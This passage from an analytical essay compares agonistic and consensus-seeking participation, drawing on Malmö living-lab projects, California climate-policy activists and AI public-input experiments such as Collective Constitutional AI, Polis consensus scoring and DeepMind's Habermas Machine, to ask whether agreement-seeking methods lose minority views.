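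Much of this would be familiar to participatory designers, especially those who practice infrastructuring. The emphasis on keeping things unfinished is more distinctive, and it carries a risk. Lowndes and Paxton praise Porto Alegre for not writing participatory budgeting into municipal law, because people could then restructure or even abandon it. A mayor who disliked sharing power could use the same freedom. Weak groups often need a rule that is hard to change, and the drivers would probably rather have a permanent right to a parking bay than an annual chance to argue for one.

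Lowndes and Paxton leave open what to do about citizens who won't listen to the other side, and how to decide whom to exclude. People who have to live with the outcome of a contest can't disregard it, but Lowndes and Paxton write that agonists don't concern themselves with the outcome.

### What a provisional decision needs

None of these writers explains what would make a decision provisional in practice. Four elements follow from their arguments when combined with the working rules of standards bodies: a rule for closing discussion, a record of dissent, a named decision-maker, and a date or trigger for reopening the decision. None of the writers proposes all four together.

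A closing rule sets in advance what will end a discussion, such as a vote on a fixed day or a chair's finding of rough consensus. This addresses Weinstock's complaint. It also protects people who need a change, because without it anyone content with the current arrangement can win by continuing to talk.

The recorded dissent sets out the losing side's objection, preferably in its own words, and the reply. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, has a template for its council's rulings on formal objections. Under this template, the council must give a rationale, which should address each argument the objector raised. With a similar record in the forum, newcomers would see that the drivers had objected and why the others went ahead, and the drivers would not have to make their whole case again.

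Mouffe demands that people take responsibility for what they exclude, so the record of a decision should name whoever made it. The forum's record would name the two moderators who chose the wording, because the drivers would not know whom to question or vote out if it read only "the forum decided".

The difference between fallible and contingent decisions matters in practice when a group considers reopening one. Under a draft policy of the W3C's Silver Task Force, which worked on accessibility guidelines, facilitators ask anyone outside the group who objects after a decision to read the earlier discussion and show how it failed to address the concern. If the objection raises "substantial new information", they reopen the matter, and otherwise they record it. This is a good rule for catching mistakes, and it keeps a group from repeating the same debate. But it would do little for the drivers,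 whose objection is the same as last year's. They lost because the others gave more weight to quiet evenings, and new facts may never emerge. A decision in that kind of dispute also needs a set date for review.

A trigger is still useful for things that can't wait, such as the pharmacy moving its entrance. As with the drivers' veto, it helps if the old wording lapses on the date, so the side that likes it also has to come.

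These arrangements have drawbacks. Each reopening takes up evenings, which will tend to favor people who have more of them free. Reopening also can't undo some consequences. A driver who moved away in March because she couldn't get her prescriptions won't be there to vote if the forum rewrites a summary in June.

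## Whether open conflict helps weaker groups

Agonists expect weaker groups to do better when a conflict stays in the open than when somebody declares it settled. A group may do better by gaining money, skills and contacts from the dispute, or by gaining more say in the decisions that affect it. Drivers who take part in a city forum, for example, could make contacts in the planning department and still have nowhere to park near the pharmacy.

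### Hip-hop on the bus

In 2007, researchers in Malmö, a segregated Swedish city of about 300,000 people, set up a "living lab", a place where designers develop products and services with users in everyday surroundings. *Agonistic participatory design* (Björgvinsson, Ehn and Hillgren, 2012) reports that Malmö Living Labs ran about 50 experiments in almost five years, with about 500 participants and more than 25 organizations and companies. The researchers looked for groups at the margins of Swedish society and let each group's concerns determine the topic and the other partners. Funders partly constrained these choices, as one expected new media products made with private companies and another expected new jobs.

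One of their first partners was RGRA ("The Voice and Face of the Street"), a hip-hop organization for young people from immigrant families in Malmö's suburbs. Many of its members felt that the press had given their neighborhoods a bad name. Young people there could spend up to two hours a day on the bus to and from school, so RGRA and the researchers had the idea of sending the group's music to passengers' phones over Bluetooth. Do-Fi, a company that develops Bluetooth services, joined because it saw a possible product. The bus operator Veolia hoped for a new service and something to distract teenagers from damaging the seats.

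RGRA had mixed feelings about Veolia. The company's international branch was building transport infrastructure in East Jerusalem, which many Arabs regard as occupied Palestinian territory, but RGRA stood to gain money and contacts. It took part on the condition that its logo never appear next to Veolia's in press material.

This resembles the agreements Sunstein describes, in which people act together without agreeing on their reasons. RGRA kept its objection and got its music onto the buses. But the condition was a weak way to contest anything. Nobody who saw one logo could have known why the other was missing, and Veolia gave up almost nothing. The experiment also raised the question of why only businesses could lease media space on a bus, but the researchers didn't take it up with the company.

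RGRA did gain resources. It became a formal organization to apply for grants, and it founded a company with Do-Fi. RGRA and a game developer also sold routes to the city for a mobile game in which players explore the suburbs by answering quizzes, and they split the profits. Björgvinsson and colleagues still weren't sure that RGRA would gain as much from the collaboration as the companies and the university would.

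### The women who would only work together

When the lab's researchers asked officials whom to work with in the district of Rosengård, the officials kept naming the same two organizations, both well established and supported by the municipality. The researchers wanted a less visible group, and RGRA put them in touch with the Herrgård women's association, the immigrant women who cooked for companies and refugee teenagers. The association had 200 adult members, many of whom could not read. Choosing it was probably the most clearly agonistic thing the lab did, because a designer who started from the city's own list of stakeholders would not have met these women.

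The women had little experience of Swedish business, so the lab introduced them to the Göran Network, a large group of businesswomen. At first this went well, and the two groups began planning a catering service and a book of children's stories. Then the organizers wanted to pair individual women from one group with women from the other. The association's members didn't want to leave their group. They said they would only dare to approach Swedish society together, whereas the businesswomen thought women's rights had to start with the individual. When the researchers wrote their paper, it was unclear whether the collaboration would continue.

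More information would not have resolved this dispute, since each side seems to have understood the other. Mouffe would call it a conflict of values. The conflict did not obviously help the association. Its members refused the terms, but doing so risked the business contacts they had come for.

The women faced much worse than a failed partnership when attackers firebombed their association's premises twice in one summer and its documents were stolen. The association had not been given new premises, and Björgvinsson and colleagues call the police and public authorities "alarmingly passive". They present the attacks as a consequence of challenging authority, but they don't identify the attackers or their motive, so the attacks may have been unrelated to the lab's work. Still, designers who make a vulnerable group more visible can't control who notices it. The women usually avoided trouble at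 home by keeping quiet about what they did, and they may have judged the risks of publicity better than an agonist who wants conflicts in the open.

### An incubator in two parts

The third case comes closest to a contest over an actual decision. The city was considering an incubator to help projects with social aims get started, and it let the lab run three workshops on the incubator's design. The researchers built the workshops around six prospective users, including RGRA and the women's association, as well as Feedus, a group of young men who wanted to open a repair and recycling workshop. Most of the civil servants, investors and business developers accepted a supporting role, but a few of the most powerful left and pursued their aims in less public places.

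The city had wanted a central office with a few employees, such as business developers. Many workshop participants preferred several locations in the districts, close to groups that were already active there, and participants generally thought social innovators should be among the main owners. The researchers took these results to the two officials who were preparing the proposal. The officials doubted that the city council would support a distributed incubator, but they saw that a central office would need ideas from the districts. So they wrote a plan that connected a conventional incubator with a "pre-incubator" that incorporated most of the workshops' findings. The city decided to invest in the plan and began setting up several pre-incubators in its most contentious districts.

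The districts gained something over the city's original idea, but they lost the main point of the workshops' proposal because the central office remained. Björgvinsson and colleagues conclude that, in one respect, existing power relations had not changed, because the people who walked out would get the ordinary incubator they wanted.

That walkout poses a difficulty for agonism, because adversaries can't confront each other if one of them leaves. The workshops gave the strongest participants no reason to stay, and they lost little by leaving because they had other ways to reach the city's decision-makers. As with the drivers' veto, leverage depended on what would happen without an agreement.

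The decisive step was also not very open, since it took place in a meeting between researchers and officials that the six groups apparently didn't attend. The districts probably needed both the rival plan that the workshops gave the officials and the officials' knowledge of how to write it so that a council would pass it. One participant valued the workshops for a different reason. He exclaimed, "We are the social incubator", because they already gave people like him contacts and a place to try out ideas. Feedus later got funding with support from an experienced social entrepreneur its members had met at the workshops.

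Björgvinsson and colleagues write that the contests and the infrastructuring behind them were too short-lived, and that they found it hard to present the results in a way that would challenge dominant groups. They wonder whether they and RGRA should have confronted the bus company over its digital space and its business in the Middle East. They also wonder whether they should have made public the women's dispute with the business network, or the violence. In their view, only the incubator became a lasting public contest, and even that might end up as an ordinary job incubator. They ask whether their gatherings were really agonistic and whether they could have included more representatives of prevailing power.

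Still, they count it as a success that the projects raised questions such as what kind of public space a bus is. That is a weak standard for success if only the people already in the workshop hear the questions.

### Arguing with a computer model

The Malmö researchers had to bring weaker groups into contact with stronger ones. The environmental justice activists in *Agonistic Arrangements* (Sivakumar, 2024) already served on a committee that advises the California Air Resources Board, the state agency in charge of cutting carbon emissions. They wanted to know whether serving on it was worth their time. The paper draws on more than three years of fieldwork with them.

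The Board had commissioned a set of linked computer models that projected California's economy, energy use, air quality and health, and it asked committee members which inputs they would change. Members had very little time to learn how the models worked. When they made recommendations, the Board replied that these were not economically viable. Members often objected at meetings, but staff tended not to respond, and the discussion moved on to the next agenda item.

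Sivakumar, a designer and researcher, collected these unfinished arguments. Sivakumar wrote memos about the tensions in the field notes, picked out themes, turned the themes into diagrams and printed sheets, and presented these to the activists for discussion.

The first set of diagrams, in 2022, addressed the phrase "economically viable". A lawyer had advised the committee to stay out of economics. Sivakumar argued that it couldn't, because the Board could only adopt measures it considered economically feasible, and the diagrams showed where the Board's idea of feasibility came from. The economic projections relied on federal figures for employment by industry. They left little room for the jobs that activists thought a fair transition would require, such as care work, health education and community oversight of polluters. The lawyer came to agree with Sivakumar. A few days later, the committee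 used the diagrams in a formal presentation to the Board, and the committee later demanded a version of the model that included a care-based economy.

A second workshop, which grew out of an August 2023 memo, dealt with a state program that gives tradable credits to producers of alternative fuels. Large dairies could earn them by making fuel from the methane in manure. The activists believed that this rewarded farms for producing more waste beside communities that already suffered from pollution. The group discussed what the program would look like if its auctions favored healthy soil over the highest bidder, and identified soil-health groups as possible allies. The Board treated the manure as "feedstock", which one of the committee's chairs later challenged.

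In both cases, the activists came away with sharper arguments, which is good evidence that a designer can help a weaker group argue. An agency can easily ignore the complaint that its model is unjust, but the complaint that its employment data leave out care workers is harder to ignore because it is a specific claim with a specific remedy.

There is much less evidence that the group gained power. Sivakumar reports no change in the models or the fuel credits. The committee became permanent between the two workshops, but Sivakumar credits the activists and doesn't link the change to the diagrams. In the summer of 2024, two years after the first workshop, one of the chairs said at a meeting with the Board, "We are stuck!" The staff did not respond, and she let the meeting move on.

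The activists and their allies met in the workshops without the Board's staff. There they did the useful work of figuring out what to say at the official meetings, where the open conflict took place. The drivers might likewise get more from an evening on their own with the city's parking data than from a third public debate with the residents.

### When taking part leaves a group worse off

Neither project ended with a group clearly weaker than before, but another of the Malmö lab's collaborations did, according to a retrospective by Björgvinsson and Keshavarz. Björgvinsson had been one of the main researchers on that collaboration. The group, which they don't name, was a youth music organization from Rosengård. In 2008, it was going to broadcast from a national charity event in which radio and television presenters spend six days locked in a glass house on a public square.

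The media company running the event and one of the researchers were also trying to sell a television program starring the organization's leader. The researchers argued among themselves about how to present the broadcast. In the end, the lab and the company put the leader's name on the web channel instead of the organization's, without involving the young members in the decision.

During the same six days, a long-running dispute in Rosengård over premises used by a mosque and several associations turned into an occupation, with clashes that made international news. The district administration, which provided the music organization's rooms and had been trying to recruit some of its leaders, suddenly complained that the organization was doing too little in the area. Under these pressures the organization broke apart, and one faction demanded that the web channel be shut down. The researchers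 had treated the group as a single party that one person could represent. Björgvinsson and Keshavarz conclude that the project empowered the researchers, the company and one individual.

An agonist could reply that this wasn't agonism, because the people with the most at stake never got to take part in the argument. That is true, but the reply has the same weakness as the Habermasian defense of agreements that collapse.

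In *The Corruption of Co-Design* (2023), Otto von Busch and Karl Palmås argue that betrayal and decay are common in co-design projects, and that designers miss this because they think too much about ideals. By corruption they mainly mean that a project can damage the relationships it enters, and that participants often end up working against the interests they came with.

In a companion essay, *Design is… corrupting*, von Busch and Palmås (2023) describe a Swedish inquiry into publicly funded welfare on which one of them sat. The inquiry's organizers promoted service design because it appealed to parties on both sides of the privatization debate. Designers would use empathy to find out what people truly needed, rather than what they had a formal right to. An old woman might then take part in a friendly workshop while somebody else negotiated away her right to a hearing aid. The example shows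 how consensus among politicians can depend on moving a dispute about rights into a setting where people no longer recognize it as one.

They recommend what they call Realdesign, after *Realpolitik*. Before starting, designers should ask who is doing what to whom, and in whose interest. They should judge a project by its outcome rather than by their intentions, and remember that change can make things worse. Designers following this approach would have asked who stood to gain from the leader's name on the website at the music organization, and would have planned for the strongest participants walking out of the incubator.

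Ehn objected that "Machiavelli for democratic designers" sounds like a contradiction in terms. Von Busch and Palmås reply that Machiavelli wrote both a defense of democracy and a cold analysis of power, and that people can't defend democracy without such an analysis. They also count agonistic design as an ally, since political theorists class Mouffe as a realist. On this view, the project in Malmö went wrong mainly because the researchers forgot Mouffe's ideas when a friendly company offered to help. The reply is convincing on this point. But von Busch and Palmås also claim that participants betray their original interests "more often than not", and one anecdote can't establish how often that happens.

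### People who don't come to fight

In *Participatory Design Practices in Mental Health in the UK*, Pierri (2018) objects instead that agonistic designers assume people are ready to contest things, and can't explain why those with the most to complain about so often do nothing. Long experience of inequality had convinced some people Pierri met in mental health services that they weren't well enough to know what was best for them. If a workshop seats them beside professionals and treats everyone as equally able to speak, the professionals will do most of the talking. Pierri calls this the paradox of participation, because assuming that people are equal sidelines the people the workshop is for.

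Services also have a particular kind of participant in mind. They invite patients to comment on how a service runs, but don't encourage them to protest together against cuts. Patients who do so may be called irresponsible.

From 2012, Pierri spent four years with a mental health organization trying to create the readiness that agonists take for granted. In a project on helping people back into work, the team trained five researchers, some of them staff and some with mental health problems. These researchers chose the topics, found people to interview and drew out the first themes. The workshops that followed were open only to staff and people who had experienced mental health problems. Participants compared stories of falling ill, sometimes from pressure at work, and losing their jobs. They came to see these stories as a shared experience of discrimination, and as an answer to the charge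 that people on benefits are "scroungers".

This is a sensible way to begin, and it resembles what Sivakumar did in California. Pierri acknowledges that the work can take years, that people react in different ways when invited to see their problems as political, and that collective action is far from certain even if they come to see them that way.

Pierri's objection applies more to some groups than others. The Herrgård women had founded their association years before any designer got involved, and they knew quite well what terms they would accept. RGRA already had members, a website and ambitions. The Malmö researchers sought out groups that were marginal but organized, which may be why open conflict seemed workable to them. The forum's ten drivers are perhaps closer to Pierri's patients if each of them has quietly stopped going to the pharmacy and assumes nothing can be done.

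The argument about whom participation serves has continued. Wang (2026) notes in *Co-design in the street* that participatory projects also serve the political aims of those who govern. Villari and Scupelli (2026) describe inclusion in *Reframing Participation* as a fragile obligation that takes continuing labor and time.

### Doing without the powerful

Björgvinsson eventually drew a more radical conclusion from Malmö in *Managing Collaborative Critique in Times of Financialisation Capitalism* (2017). Björgvinsson writes that large media and technology companies ended up setting the direction of the lab's early partnerships, at the expense of cultural producers and associations. The researchers had "wrongly believed" that they could combine consensus and dissensus by gathering very unequal partners around a common project. On this account, bringing a marginal group into an established partnership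 mostly gives the partnership legitimacy.

Weaker partners can instead work with people who share their values, and approach powerful partners only after making most of the decisions. The lab tried this in 2009 with *Nasty Old People*, a feature film made without money from the Swedish Film Institute. When the film had trouble finding a distributor, the filmmakers, the researchers and some students arranged for the file-sharing site The Pirate Bay to distribute it for free. People downloaded it 14,000 times in five days, and volunteers translated it into thirteen languages. Donations repaid the director's bank loan of 10,000 euros, and Swedish public television showed the film a year later.

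That is a better result than RGRA got from the bus company, and the filmmakers didn't have to persuade anyone who was against them. But unlike most weak groups, they could reach viewers without a distributor's permission, and they had one of the best-known websites of its kind as an ally. The drivers can't build their own street, and a group that needs something its opponent controls eventually has to deal with that opponent. Working separately can at most improve the group's position when it does.

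Björgvinsson doesn't reject consensus altogether, and the lab didn't simply replace one strategy with the other, since the incubator workshops brought unequal partners together again. *Counter-hegemonic practices; dynamic interplay between agonism, commoning and strategic design*, which looks back on seven years of work on urban development, also replies to the critics. It proposes alternating between phases in which people contest decisions or practice commoning (running a shared resource together) and phases in which designers build alliances with powerful organizations. The article acknowledges tensions between these approaches. An ally that has just supported a group may dislike the next phase of contestation, and the group may then skip it.

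### What cases without a comparison can show

All these accounts are case studies without comparison groups, but they are still useful. One case can show that something is possible, and the incubator shows that a city may change its plan after a contest that marginal groups helped to lead. One case can also refute a general claim, and the music organization refutes the claim that participation is harmless as long as the designers mean well. Cases can also reveal how things go wrong, such as when powerful people leave the room, which a survey would probably have recorded only as a few missing answers.

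These cases can't show that open conflict worked better than an alternative would have. RGRA and Do-Fi might have started a company after an ordinary business meeting, and officials trying to please everyone might have invented pre-incubators without any contest. Finding out would require a comparison with similar groups whose designers worked toward agreement, or who had no designers.

It is just as hard to prove failure from a lack of visible change. Björgvinsson cites a newspaper report that Rosengård had 345 research and development projects between 2000 and 2011, at a cost of 319 million kronor, without improvement in school results or employment. But the district might have done worse without the projects, and many of them may never have aimed to improve either outcome.

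Björgvinsson and colleagues describe only three collaborations in detail out of some 50 experiments, so readers can't tell how typical the three are. The three don't include the breakup of the music organization, although it had happened four years earlier. In Malmö and California, the people who designed the projects also judged them. They were unusually self-critical, and the harshest account of the Malmö lab comes from one of its own researchers, but participants may still have been reluctant to tell them that a project had been a waste of time.

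Comparing the two approaches would be difficult but possible. A city with a dozen districts waiting for the same program could randomly assign each district facilitators who look for agreement or facilitators who keep the dispute open. Without random assignment, researchers could still record at the start what each group wants, and have someone outside the project check a few years later who got it. In Malmö, that would have meant asking Feedus, RGRA and the women's association at the first workshop what they needed from an incubator, and returning in 2017 to see who had a desk in the central office.

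## Whether agreement-seeking methods for AI lose minority views

The Malmö projects had no comparison groups, but people who build AI systems can run a process online with thousands of participants and compare the results. Since 2023, some have asked the public how AI should behave, and others have used AI to help people agree about politics. Most of these projects look for statements that nearly everyone, or every group, will accept. If Mouffe is right, this search should exclude some views, and the published data sometimes show which ones were excluded.

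### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In 2023, Anthropic's assistant Claude followed a constitution that the company's employees had put together. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, tried to find out what members of the public would write instead.

A survey company recruited 1,002 adults, a representative sample of the United States by age, gender, income and region, but the researchers couldn't balance the sample by race with the company's data. They screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, because pilot tests without this filter had produced confused and off-topic statements. Participants used Polis, an open-source platform where people write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. The researchers supplied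 21 statements to start with, and participants had to vote on at least 30 before adding their own. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The Collective Intelligence Project then removed duplicate, nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant or technically impossible statements, which left 275. The researchers ranked these by a consensus score and worked down the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. They merged similar statements and rewrote each as an instruction, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The finished public constitution has 75 principles.

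They trained a model on the public constitution using Constitutional AI, a method in which a model compares two possible answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. They trained a second model the same way on Anthropic's constitution. The two did equally well on tests of language and math, and people who talked to both found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test.

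### How the consensus score works

Polis first sorts participants into opinion groups by placing people who vote alike near one another on a two-dimensional map and then identifying clusters. In Anthropic's experiment it found two groups, the smaller with roughly a third of the participants.

The score is called group-informed consensus, or group-aware consensus in the paper by Huang and colleagues. To calculate it, Polis estimates the probability that a member of each group will agree with the statement, then multiplies the estimates. If *A* members of a group agree and *V* members vote, the estimate is (*A* + 1)/(*V* + 2). The added numbers keep a few votes from being treated as certainty, so a group whose only vote is "agree" gets 2/3 instead of 1. Because the score multiplies the estimates, strong support in one group can't make up for very weak support in another.

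Suppose the forum's 100 members vote on three rules for their assistant, and the opinion groups happen to match the residents, the shopkeepers and the disabled drivers.

| Proposed rule | Residents | Shopkeepers | Disabled drivers | Total in favor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set out every group's arguments | 48/60 | 21/30 | 6/10 | 75 | 0.317 |
| Present the plan as the forum's position | 58/60 | 18/30 | 2/10 | 78 | 0.141 |
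| Always mention that the plan cuts off disabled drivers | 6/60 | 6/30 | 10/10 | 22 | 0.023 |

The first rule's score is 49/62 × 22/32 × 7/12, or about 0.317. In a straight vote, the second rule would win 78 to 75. The score reverses that order because only two drivers support the second rule, which multiplies its score by 3/12. Eight drivers have blocked a rule that 78 members supported, so the method is not plain majority rule.

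But the drivers' own rule comes last either way. All ten drivers support it, but hardly anyone else does. Like a veto, the score helps a small group block a rule but not pass one. The drivers might still do fairly well, since the winning rule requires the assistant to set out every group's arguments, including the drivers' argument that the plan cuts them off. That depends on how faithfully the assistant follows the rule.

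It also depends on Polis putting the drivers in a group of their own. Polis has no data on who drives or who owns a shop, and it could easily group the drivers with the shopkeepers if many of them vote alike. With a combined group of 40, the first rule would score 0.527 and the second 0.476, which is much closer. If three more shopkeepers then came to support the second rule, it would win by 0.544 to 0.527. With the drivers in a separate group, the same three votes would leave the second rule far behind, at 0.164 to 0.317.

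### What the public constitution left out

The researchers' stopping point of 95 ideas corresponded to a minimum score of 0.723. With two groups, a statement needed about 85 percent agreement in each to reach it. The smaller group could therefore block almost anything, but a minority that Polis hadn't identified as a group could not. If 5 percent of each group objected to a statement and everyone else agreed, the statement would score about 0.90 and go into the constitution. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) says that the process involves "a kind of rule by the majority", which is a fair description of how it treats scattered minorities but not the smaller opinion group.

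The researchers left out two opposing statements because the two opinion groups disagreed about them. One would have had the AI put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other would have had it put individual liberty and responsibility above collective welfare. Mouffe considers this sort of dispute permanent, and leaving it out of the constitution doesn't keep it from coming up. A user may well ask whether the city should close a street for the good of most residents, and the model will have to respond.

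Some of the principles that passed also conflict with each other. One favors answers that go along with a user's questions "without filter", while another favors the least toxic answer. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model, and the participants had no vote on them.

Other statements, including "AI should not be trained with the principles of DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) and "AI should be an ordained minister", failed because few people in either group supported them. The first expresses a real political position, and leaving out the second matters less, but the score doesn't reflect this difference.

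The results for minorities were mixed. One of the researchers' starting statements was that the AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities, but no such principle appears among the final 75. The public constitution does include a principle favoring answers that are accessible and adaptable to people with disabilities, a principle that Anthropic's own constitution lacked. The model trained on the public constitution also showed a comparatively large drop in disability bias. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it added a principle on disability rights to Claude's constitution and credited this experiment. So an agreement-seeking method can pick up a minority's interests that the developer has missed. This seems easiest when a statement favors considering the minority without putting anyone else second. The forum's drivers could probably win support for "mention access for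 disabled people", but the residents are unlikely to vote for "the plan cuts off disabled drivers" because it is an accusation.

Huang and colleagues did not break down the votes by demographic group, partly for privacy and partly because they didn't want to claim to speak for anyone. Their paper therefore can't show whether, for example, older participants disliked a principle that everyone else approved. They did publish the anonymized votes and examples of the statements they excluded, so researchers can see the dissent, although someone talking to the model would never come across it. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a blog post about the experiment, also lists the judgment calls behind it, including some that the team was unsure about.

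Participants agreed more than one might expect. The median statement scored 0.25 on a polarization index from 0 to 1, where 1 means an even split. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that public participation could overcome partisan divides. That may be too hopeful, because it is easy to agree that an AI should be respectful or honest. They also note that people can share a principle and disagree about how to apply it, just as the forum's members all want the assistant to be "balanced" but may disagree about what that means.

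The researchers also compared how the models and Americans of different political views answered opinion surveys. The public model's constitution was made from what people agreed on, but its answers were two to three percentage points less similar than the other model's to those of every group, from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this is because the public model declined to give an opinion more often, which many users would want from an assistant.

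### A machine that writes the common ground

Polis picks out statements that participants have written, while the Habermas Machine, built by researchers at Google DeepMind, generates new ones. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested the Habermas Machine with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

Participants usually worked in groups of five and never spoke to one another. Each person spent five minutes writing a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements from these opinions. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system combined the predictions as equally weighted ballots in a ranked-choice election. The members then ranked the leading drafts themselves and wrote private critiques of the winner.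 The system used the critiques to draft revised statements, and the members ranked those as well. A round on one question took about 15 minutes.

To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups, each with a sixth member who acted as mediator. They trained these mediators and promised them a bonus for each statement that the group preferred to the machine's. Group members preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time, a modest lead over amateur mediators. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging about 126 words to the mediators' 105, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

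The members also moved closer together. In one set of groups, the share in which everyone was on the same side of a question rose from 22.8 percent to 38.6 percent. Another 372 people only read and rated one another's opinions, and their groups didn't converge. Deliberative democrats may find that slightly awkward, because they expect exposure to other people's reasons to produce some convergence. In this experiment, people moved only after they had a joint statement to react to. A human mediator seemed to have the same effect in the rounds the human won.

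### Minorities in groups of five

Tessler and colleagues checked whether the machine's statements favored the majority. They used software that represents the meaning of a text as a point in space, drew a line from "agree" to "disagree" for each question, and measured where each opinion and each group statement fell on it. On average, 29 percent of a group's members were in the minority. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first group statement, exactly in proportion to their numbers, and 0.36 in the version revised after the critiques. It appears that the first version tended to suit the majority, the minority complained, and the revision moved toward the minority. Members preferred the revised version about two-thirds of the time.

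This is the best evidence that a method built to produce agreement can respond to dissent, and a separate test with 245 people strengthens it. The machine wrote some revisions with the critiques and some without them, and groups ranked those that used the critiques higher.

However, this measurement shows only how far a statement leans toward one side, not whether it includes that side's reasons. A statement about the street could move toward the drivers by sounding less enthusiastic about the closure, without mentioning the pharmacy. The researchers also asked 155 outside raters to judge the statements. The raters found the machine's statements clearer than the human mediators' and better at capturing the majority's view, but their ratings showed no significant difference in whether the statements included the minority's view.

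The participants' own opinions drifted toward the majority. The majority's share of the group grew in 29 to 32 percent of the rounds that began with a disagreement, while the minority's grew in 20 to 26 percent. People may have changed their minds because the majority had better arguments, or because they noticed that they were outnumbered. Social pressure was probably weaker than in a meeting, since everybody wrote in private. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, which defends the approach, reports that participants almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view.

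Minorities in these groups were large, at one or two people out of five. If the forum divided its members at random into groups of five, about 58 percent of the groups would have no disabled driver, and the machine couldn't give weight to an opinion that nobody in the group had written down.

Wichers, in *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, objects that the designers built the system to produce agreement and treated agreement as proof that it had worked. This criticism of the headline results is fair, although Tessler and colleagues also measured what happened to the minority. Wichers adds that the researchers chose the questions and vetted them to avoid provoking offensive comments, so the participants didn't control the agenda, which would violate one of Habermas's conditions for a fair discussion.

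According to Wichers, the machine requires a single statement that the group endorses, and anything else is a failure. In the experiments, though, the procedure produced a winning statement however little some members liked it. Those members could give it a low rating and criticize it, but they couldn't attach a dissenting opinion the way a judge can.

Wichers also quotes the philosopher Henrik Skaug Sætra, who fears that people will examine a machine's statement less critically if they believe the machine is neutral. The experiment gives this some support, because the outside raters thought the machine's statements were less likely than the human mediators' to express the writer's own opinion. The raters may have been right, but the losing side has a harder time arguing with a statement that seems to come from nobody.

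### OpenAI's ten teams

In 2023, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI program gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out ways for the public to influence AI. For *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, Moats and Ganguly (2025) reviewed the results and interviewed members of several teams. OpenAI had asked for experiments with at least 500 people and gave a system modeled on Polis as an example. Nearly all the teams ended up with a variation on that system, in which participants wrote or approved statements and a formula found the ones they agreed on.

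The Meaning Alignment Institute had a chatbot repeatedly ask people why they favored a certain answer, until their answers reached values that Republicans and Democrats shared. Moats and Ganguly suspect that values become less useful as they become more widely shared. People of both parties may believe in the wisdom of elders, for example, but that belief doesn't help a chatbot answer many questions.

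The British policy institute Chatham House ran the Recursive Public project with vTaiwan, a well-known scheme for feeding public input into Taiwan's politics. vTaiwan has often used Polis to find agreement, but the project team thought that too much emphasis on consensus could hide the variety of people's opinions. The team used language models to sort statements by topic and displayed them all on a colorful map, without choosing any as winners. Members of vTaiwan said they treat such statements as the starting point for in-person negotiations. Carl Miller, who worked on the project, wanted participation to keep moving back and forth between the general and the particular.

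A map like this would keep the drivers' claim visible, however few people voted for it. But it wouldn't tell the forum what to put in the assistant's instructions, and Moats and Ganguly admit that a picture of so much disagreement may not be much help to a developer who needs a list of principles. The map's usefulness depends on the negotiation that follows, and the drivers would need to take part in that too.

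Some people are also left out before any vote takes place. OpenAI noticed that participants who were anxious about AI seemed less willing to take part. A chatbot moderator is poorly suited to people who don't want to talk to one. The Inclusive AI team recruited people with disabilities in the United States and people in poorer countries, two groups that get little attention in a representative sample. It found no significant difference between the two groups in satisfaction with various voting methods, but people who distrusted AI responded differently from those who trusted it.

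OpenAI did not have to act on any of the results. Marci Harris, of the civic technology group POPVOX, called such exercises "market research". Many of the teams had the impression that the company was not very interested in their findings.

*Collective alignment* (2025) describes how OpenAI later asked more than 1,000 people from around the world to judge sample answers to contentious questions. Their judgments mostly agreed with the company's Model Spec. Where they didn't, OpenAI considered changes to the document, adopting some and rejecting or postponing others. This came closer to real influence than the ten pilots did, because particular disagreements led to particular edits, but OpenAI alone decided which disagreements mattered. Anthropic's own staff wrote the new constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026. Neither company has given the public a binding vote on these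 documents, so whether minority views are reflected in them still depends more on the people who write the rules than on a consensus formula.

### What gets lost in the summary

The forum's winning rule, "Set out every group's arguments", leaves the assistant with the hard task of presenting them all. If language models tend to leave out unpopular arguments, the drivers could win the vote on the rule and still have their arguments omitted from the summary.

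Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, found that language models tend to lose minority views when they summarize opinions. They asked 3,000 Americans for opinions on ten questions about technology, social media and public policy, with 300 people answering each. Five leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote 750 summaries of various subsets of the opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion on one of the questions and then rated a summary, partly on how well it represented that opinion.

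The researchers used these ratings to train a small model that predicts how well a person would feel represented by a summary. They then used it to score summaries by 18 language models. The summaries consistently underrepresented minority positions. They also changed with the order of the opinions in the input, which could harm people whether or not they held a minority view.

The finding relies on the small model's scores, which had a correlation of only about 0.48 with people's ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. The best general-purpose language model tested as a judge did much worse, at about 0.20. The small model's rankings of the five original models matched people's rankings least closely on representativeness, the quality that matters most here. Companies have also released newer models since then. So the direction of the bias is more certain than its current size, and a forum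 that plans to use such summaries should test its own assistant.

*The Empty Chair* (2025) also cites research in which language models were worse at predicting the views of minorities and often caricatured them. This matters for the Habermas Machine too, because its second model in effect votes on each member's behalf when it chooses among the drafts. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* acknowledges that such a model may misjudge people who don't write in standard English, in which case their votes would count equally but misrepresent their views.

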